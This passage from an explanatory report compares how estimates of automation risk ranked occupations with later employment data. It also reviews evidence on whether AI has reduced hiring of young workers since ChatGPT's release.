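| Lassébie and Quintini | Average automatability of skills | Construction, extraction, farming | Management, social service |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks that LLMs could speed up | Better-paid work, especially with programming or writing | Manufacturing, farming, mining |
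| OECD, 2026 | Distance between AI and job requirements | Office support, production | Social service, legal work, education |

Office work is now at or near the top of most rankings, but Frey and Osborne had already given office and administrative support the highest scores of any broad group, according to the ILO. The larger change is that programmers, analysts and other professionals have moved up, while much manual work has moved down.

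The newest measures still disagree about some professions, including law. Eloundou and colleagues count the tasks that AI could speed up, so lawyers, who do a great deal of reading and writing, can be highly exposed through tasks such as drafting contracts. The OECD index compares AI with everything an occupation demands, including judgement and responsibility, and legal work has one of the largest gaps. Occupations with modest demands in every area have small gaps, which probably explains why production and food preparation come out as more exposed than law.

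The OECD ranking could also change quickly. The OECD's first ratings of AI capabilities, introduced in 2025, placed the AI systems of the time at level 2 or 3 on five-level scales. InvestmentNews reports that an advance of one level in cognitive capabilities would extend high exposure to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management. AI has become much better at programming since then, so an index that relies on the 2025 ratings may already understate the exposure of these occupations.

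None of the exposure measures includes the cost of using AI or demand for a product. Low exposure also doesn't guarantee a job is safe. The ILO gives the example of typewriter mechanics. Nobody built a machine to repair typewriters, but the mechanics lost their work when offices switched to computers.

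## What employment records show

The four estimates leave out costs, adoption, demand and new tasks, all of which affect employment. An automatable occupation can keep growing for years if its workers are cheaper than the equipment. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" also runs from 2013 until about 2033. So employment records can't yet show whether 47% of US jobs were automatable, and a healthy labour market doesn't refute the number.

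Employment records can test how the estimates rank occupations. If higher scores do mark jobs that are easier to automate, and employers automate at least some of what they can, employment should on average grow more slowly in high-scoring occupations than in low-scoring ones. Finding this pattern wouldn't confirm any headline percentage, because halving every score would change the percentage but not the ranking.

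### The OECD's test of its 2018 scores

In the OECD paper *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) compared the risk scores behind the 14% estimate with employment growth in 38 broad occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones. The overall average was 12%.

"High risk" here has yet another meaning, which is that an occupation falls in the riskier half of the 38. Even among food preparation assistants, the riskiest occupation, only about 50% of jobs had scored above 70%. The growth figures also give every occupation equal weight. When occupations are weighted by size, employment grew by 8.4% on average, according to the OECD's policy brief of the same title (2021).

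The ranking matched changes in employment fairly well, with some striking exceptions. Employment fell by 13.5% among "other clerical support workers", a residual group in the riskier half, and rose by 51.3% among information and communications technology (ICT) professionals, in the safer half. But employment of food preparation assistants, also in the riskier half, grew faster than that of every occupation except ICT professionals. The OECD describes all six occupations that shrank as high risk, although one, sales workers, ranked 20th of 38, just outside the riskier half.

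The OECD concluded that its estimates "were good predictors of subsequent employment growth". This is true of the averages, but it doesn't show that automation caused the differences in growth. Employment in rich countries had been moving towards professional work for decades, so almost any ranking of automation risk with manual and clerical work near the top would probably have been a good predictor too.

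Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth, even after the economists allowed for differences in wealth, taxes, regulation and labour market institutions. Productivity tended to grow faster in these countries, and the OECD suggests that automation lowered prices, which increased demand and created other jobs. This explanation is tentative because the data cover only 21 countries. The results support the ranking of occupations, but they show no net job destruction. Total employment grew in every country, and employment grew on average even in the riskier half of occupations.

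The employment rate of workers with little education kept pace with that of other groups, even though 74% of them were in the riskier half of occupations in 2012, compared with 13% of highly educated workers. The main reason is that their share of the working-age population fell by 4 percentage points, roughly in line with demand for their work. Those who remained became more concentrated in the six riskiest occupations, so their choice of jobs may have narrowed even though their employment rate was stable.

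### Do the Oxford scores add anything to older measures?

Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's scores for 701 US occupations against official employment figures for 2013 to 2018. They accepted that the scores were not employment forecasts and asked only whether the scores helped explain which occupations grew more slowly than others.

On their own, the scores helped predict employment growth. The fitted model gives growth of about 13% for an occupation with a score of 0% and about 6% for one with a score of 100%. Occupations above the 70% cut-off still grew by around 7% over the five years.

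Coelli and Borland then compared the scores with an older way of classifying work. Since 2003, many economists have classified work as routine or non-routine, and as cognitive or manual. Routine work follows rules that a programmer can write down. Office and sales jobs, for example, count as routine cognitive work. Some economists also use an index of how routine an occupation's tasks are. When Coelli and Borland added either the categories or the index to the model, most of the apparent effect of the Oxford scores disappeared.

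| What the model includes | Difference in growth between a score of 0 and a score of 100% | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford score alone | −6.6 percentage points | 0.006 |
| Oxford score and four types of work | −2.7 percentage points | 0.345 |
| Oxford score and routine-task index | −1.6 percentage points | 0.704 |

(The p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong by chance if none existed.)

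Frey and Osborne's risk scores overlap with the classification of occupations as routine or non-routine. They classed 81% of employment in routine cognitive occupations as high risk, but only 12% in non-routine cognitive ones. Employment in routine cognitive occupations grew by about 1%, while employment in the other three types grew by 11 to 12%. The scores therefore seem to have predicted employment growth mainly because they identified office and sales jobs, which economists already expected to do badly.

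Coelli and Borland's conclusion that the scores add no value for forecasting is stronger than the data support. With the four types of work included, the standard error is so large that the scores could plausibly lower growth by a further 8 percentage points or raise it by 3. When the model includes both the scores and the routine-task index, the index isn't statistically significant either. Five years is also a short time over which to test a study about the next one or two decades. Still, these figures don't support Frey and Osborne's argument that the older framework was inadequate for the new technology.

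One result partly supports Frey and Osborne's theory but counts against their scores. Coelli and Borland divided employment into thirds by how much perception and manipulation the work requires. Occupations in the lowest third grew about 6 percentage points less than those in the middle, as one would expect if physical dexterity protects jobs. But the highest third did no better than the middle, so the support is weak. Individual scores can also be far off. Frey and Osborne put personal care aides at high risk, but the number of aides nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

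ITIF's *Oops* compares the Oxford scores with changes in employment from 2013 to the end of 2021. Employment of insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest scores, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, fell by 8.9%. Across all occupations, higher scores tended to go with weaker employment growth, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores account for about 7% of the variation. The period includes the Covid-19 pandemic, which reduced employment in some occupations for reasons unrelated to automation.

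ITIF treats the 47% as a forecast of job losses and argues against it mainly by citing the 16 million jobs the US economy added after 2013. The weak correlation is better evidence against the scores because it tests how they rank occupations.

None of these comparisons measures whether employers actually automated the high-scoring occupations. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, came closer by using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. They found that two existing measures of vulnerability to automation helped predict which jobs were more automated, but added little predictive power once the model included 25 ordinary job features, such as whether equipment sets the pace of work. Increases in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment.

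Scholl and Hanson inferred that workers have little to fear even if an automation revolution comes. This goes well beyond their data, because they found no significant rise in average automation over the two decades and so could not observe how a revolution affects workers. Hanson also acknowledged in *Automation*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the experts' standards may have drifted. If an expert in 2019 expected more of a "highly automated" job than an expert in 1999 did, automation could have increased greatly without appearing in the reports.

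### Young workers since ChatGPT

All of these records end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The most discussed evidence since then comes from ADP, the largest US payroll company, whose monthly records cover millions of workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses them to compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI. The November 2025 version reports a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers remained stable.

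In August 2026 the same economists published an update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, which uses data to June 2026 and puts the gap at 19%. The comparable earlier figure is 15%, not 16%, because the 16% figure also adjusted for changes at each firm.

The 19% is the gap between two groups, not a 19% fall in employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Since 0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81, employment in the more exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

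The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The gap is largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use AI to support their own work, employment is flat or rising. Base pay has hardly adjusted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found declines among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge acquired through practice. This would make sense if language models are better at reproducing written knowledge than knowledge people gain through practice.

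The main rival explanation is that economic conditions reduced hiring. Exposed occupations are common in information, finance and professional services, where firms cut hiring quickly when borrowing becomes expensive or the outlook worsens. US interest rates rose sharply at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and employers tend to cut entry-level hiring first. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) accepts that interest rates affect overall employment but argues that they don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. The gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains in data that exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

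These checks make it unlikely that a technology-sector slump explains the whole pattern, but they don't establish that AI caused it. The August 2026 update contains several reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, some of the divergence began before people widely used generative AI, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The economists also adjust for changes at each firm by comparing exposed and less exposed workers at the same employer, so that a company-wide hiring freeze doesn't look like an effect of AI. With improved data, these estimates still point in the same direction, but they are less reliable because they depend more on how the economists specify the model. The economists call their results descriptive, not causal.

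### Why other studies find little effect

Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree with most other researchers that there is no widespread displacement across the economy. Researchers from the Budget Lab at Yale measured how the mix of occupations in the United States changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, they explain that if AI were automating jobs at scale, they would have expected the share of workers in the occupations at greatest risk to fall, but they found broad stability. This is good evidence against mass displacement by the summer of 2025, but we can learn little from it about workers aged 22 to 25, who are too small a group to change the national mix much.

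The OECD's Economic Outlook of June 2026 also found no sign of widespread displacement at the industry level. Fortune (2026) reports that in most economies, vacancies rose more in the industries most exposed to AI than in others over the year to April 2026. But an industry can advertise more jobs overall while hiring fewer beginners.

For its Employment Outlook, the OECD (2026) studied young people using labour force surveys from Australia, Canada, the European Union and the United States. Unemployment among recent graduates has been rising relative to the rest of the working-age population since before the pandemic. The OECD saw no turning point in this trend between mid-2023 and early 2024, when firms began using language models intensively. Among young people without degrees, relative unemployment started rising in the United States in early 2024, but it stayed flat in Canada and the euro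 area and later fell in Australia. Job advertisements in exposed occupations showed no change in trend at the end of 2023 either, even for junior positions in the United States.

The OECD concluded from this that language models have so far played a limited role, and that a weaker labour market and longer-term changes such as offshoring are more likely causes. The timing is strong evidence against AI as the main cause of graduate unemployment, because a technology can't cause a trend that began years before it. It is weaker evidence against a smaller or more gradual effect. The OECD averaged its series over four quarters, which blurs sudden changes. It also dated firms' use of AI partly by how fast they hired people with AI skills, but a company can give its staff a chatbot without hiring any such people. The OECD calls its conclusion preliminary and notes that substantial effects in particular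 occupations may not show up in broad trends.

Newer US data are consistent with this. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. They chose these months because new graduates enter the labour market then, and they thought 2026 might be the first year when firms used AI widely enough for an effect to show. Unemployment did not spike compared with the previous four summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking made the rate nearly 2 percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

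A comparison with the previous four summers would miss part of any effect that began in 2023 or 2024. A national survey also includes relatively few people in such a narrow group, so a modest rise in unemployment among the class of 2026 could go undetected, but a sudden jump would have been hard to miss.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the payroll study counts workers in particular occupations, while the OECD and Fairlie and Wu mostly measure unemployment across all occupations. Suppose a graduate who would have become a programmer in 2021 becomes a sales representative in 2026. Employment of young programmers falls by one, but unemployment doesn't change. AI could therefore be making some skilled occupations harder to enter without leaving many more graduates unemployed. No study described here has followed enough people between occupations to show whether this is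 happening.

### Did the older estimates identify these occupations?

The earlier estimates mostly did not give high risk ratings to the jobs now considered highly exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues name software engineering and customer service as examples of such jobs. Frey and Osborne rated software engineers as low risk and customer service representatives as medium risk, at 55%. In the OECD's 2018 ranking of 38 occupations by risk of automation, ICT professionals came 30th and customer service clerks 22nd. Employment grew fastest among computer professionals between 2012 and 2019, but their entry-level jobs are now among those economists worry about most.

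The OECD's 2018 ranking, the Oxford scores and current exposure measures agree mainly on clerical work. Most clerical occupations were in the riskier half of the OECD's ranking. But the food preparation assistants, assemblers and labourers it ranked as most at risk have little exposure to language models. In the payroll study, they would mostly belong to the comparison group, where employment of young people has grown.

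The age pattern is also new. Frey and Osborne gave a 23-year-old programmer the same score as a 50-year-old one, and experience was not among their bottlenecks. They did consider novices in 2023, when they compared generative AI to satellite navigation, but the comparison implied that AI would help novices compete and would push down pay. If AI is behind the gap in the payroll data, its effect so far has been nearly the opposite, with employers hiring fewer beginners and base pay barely changing.
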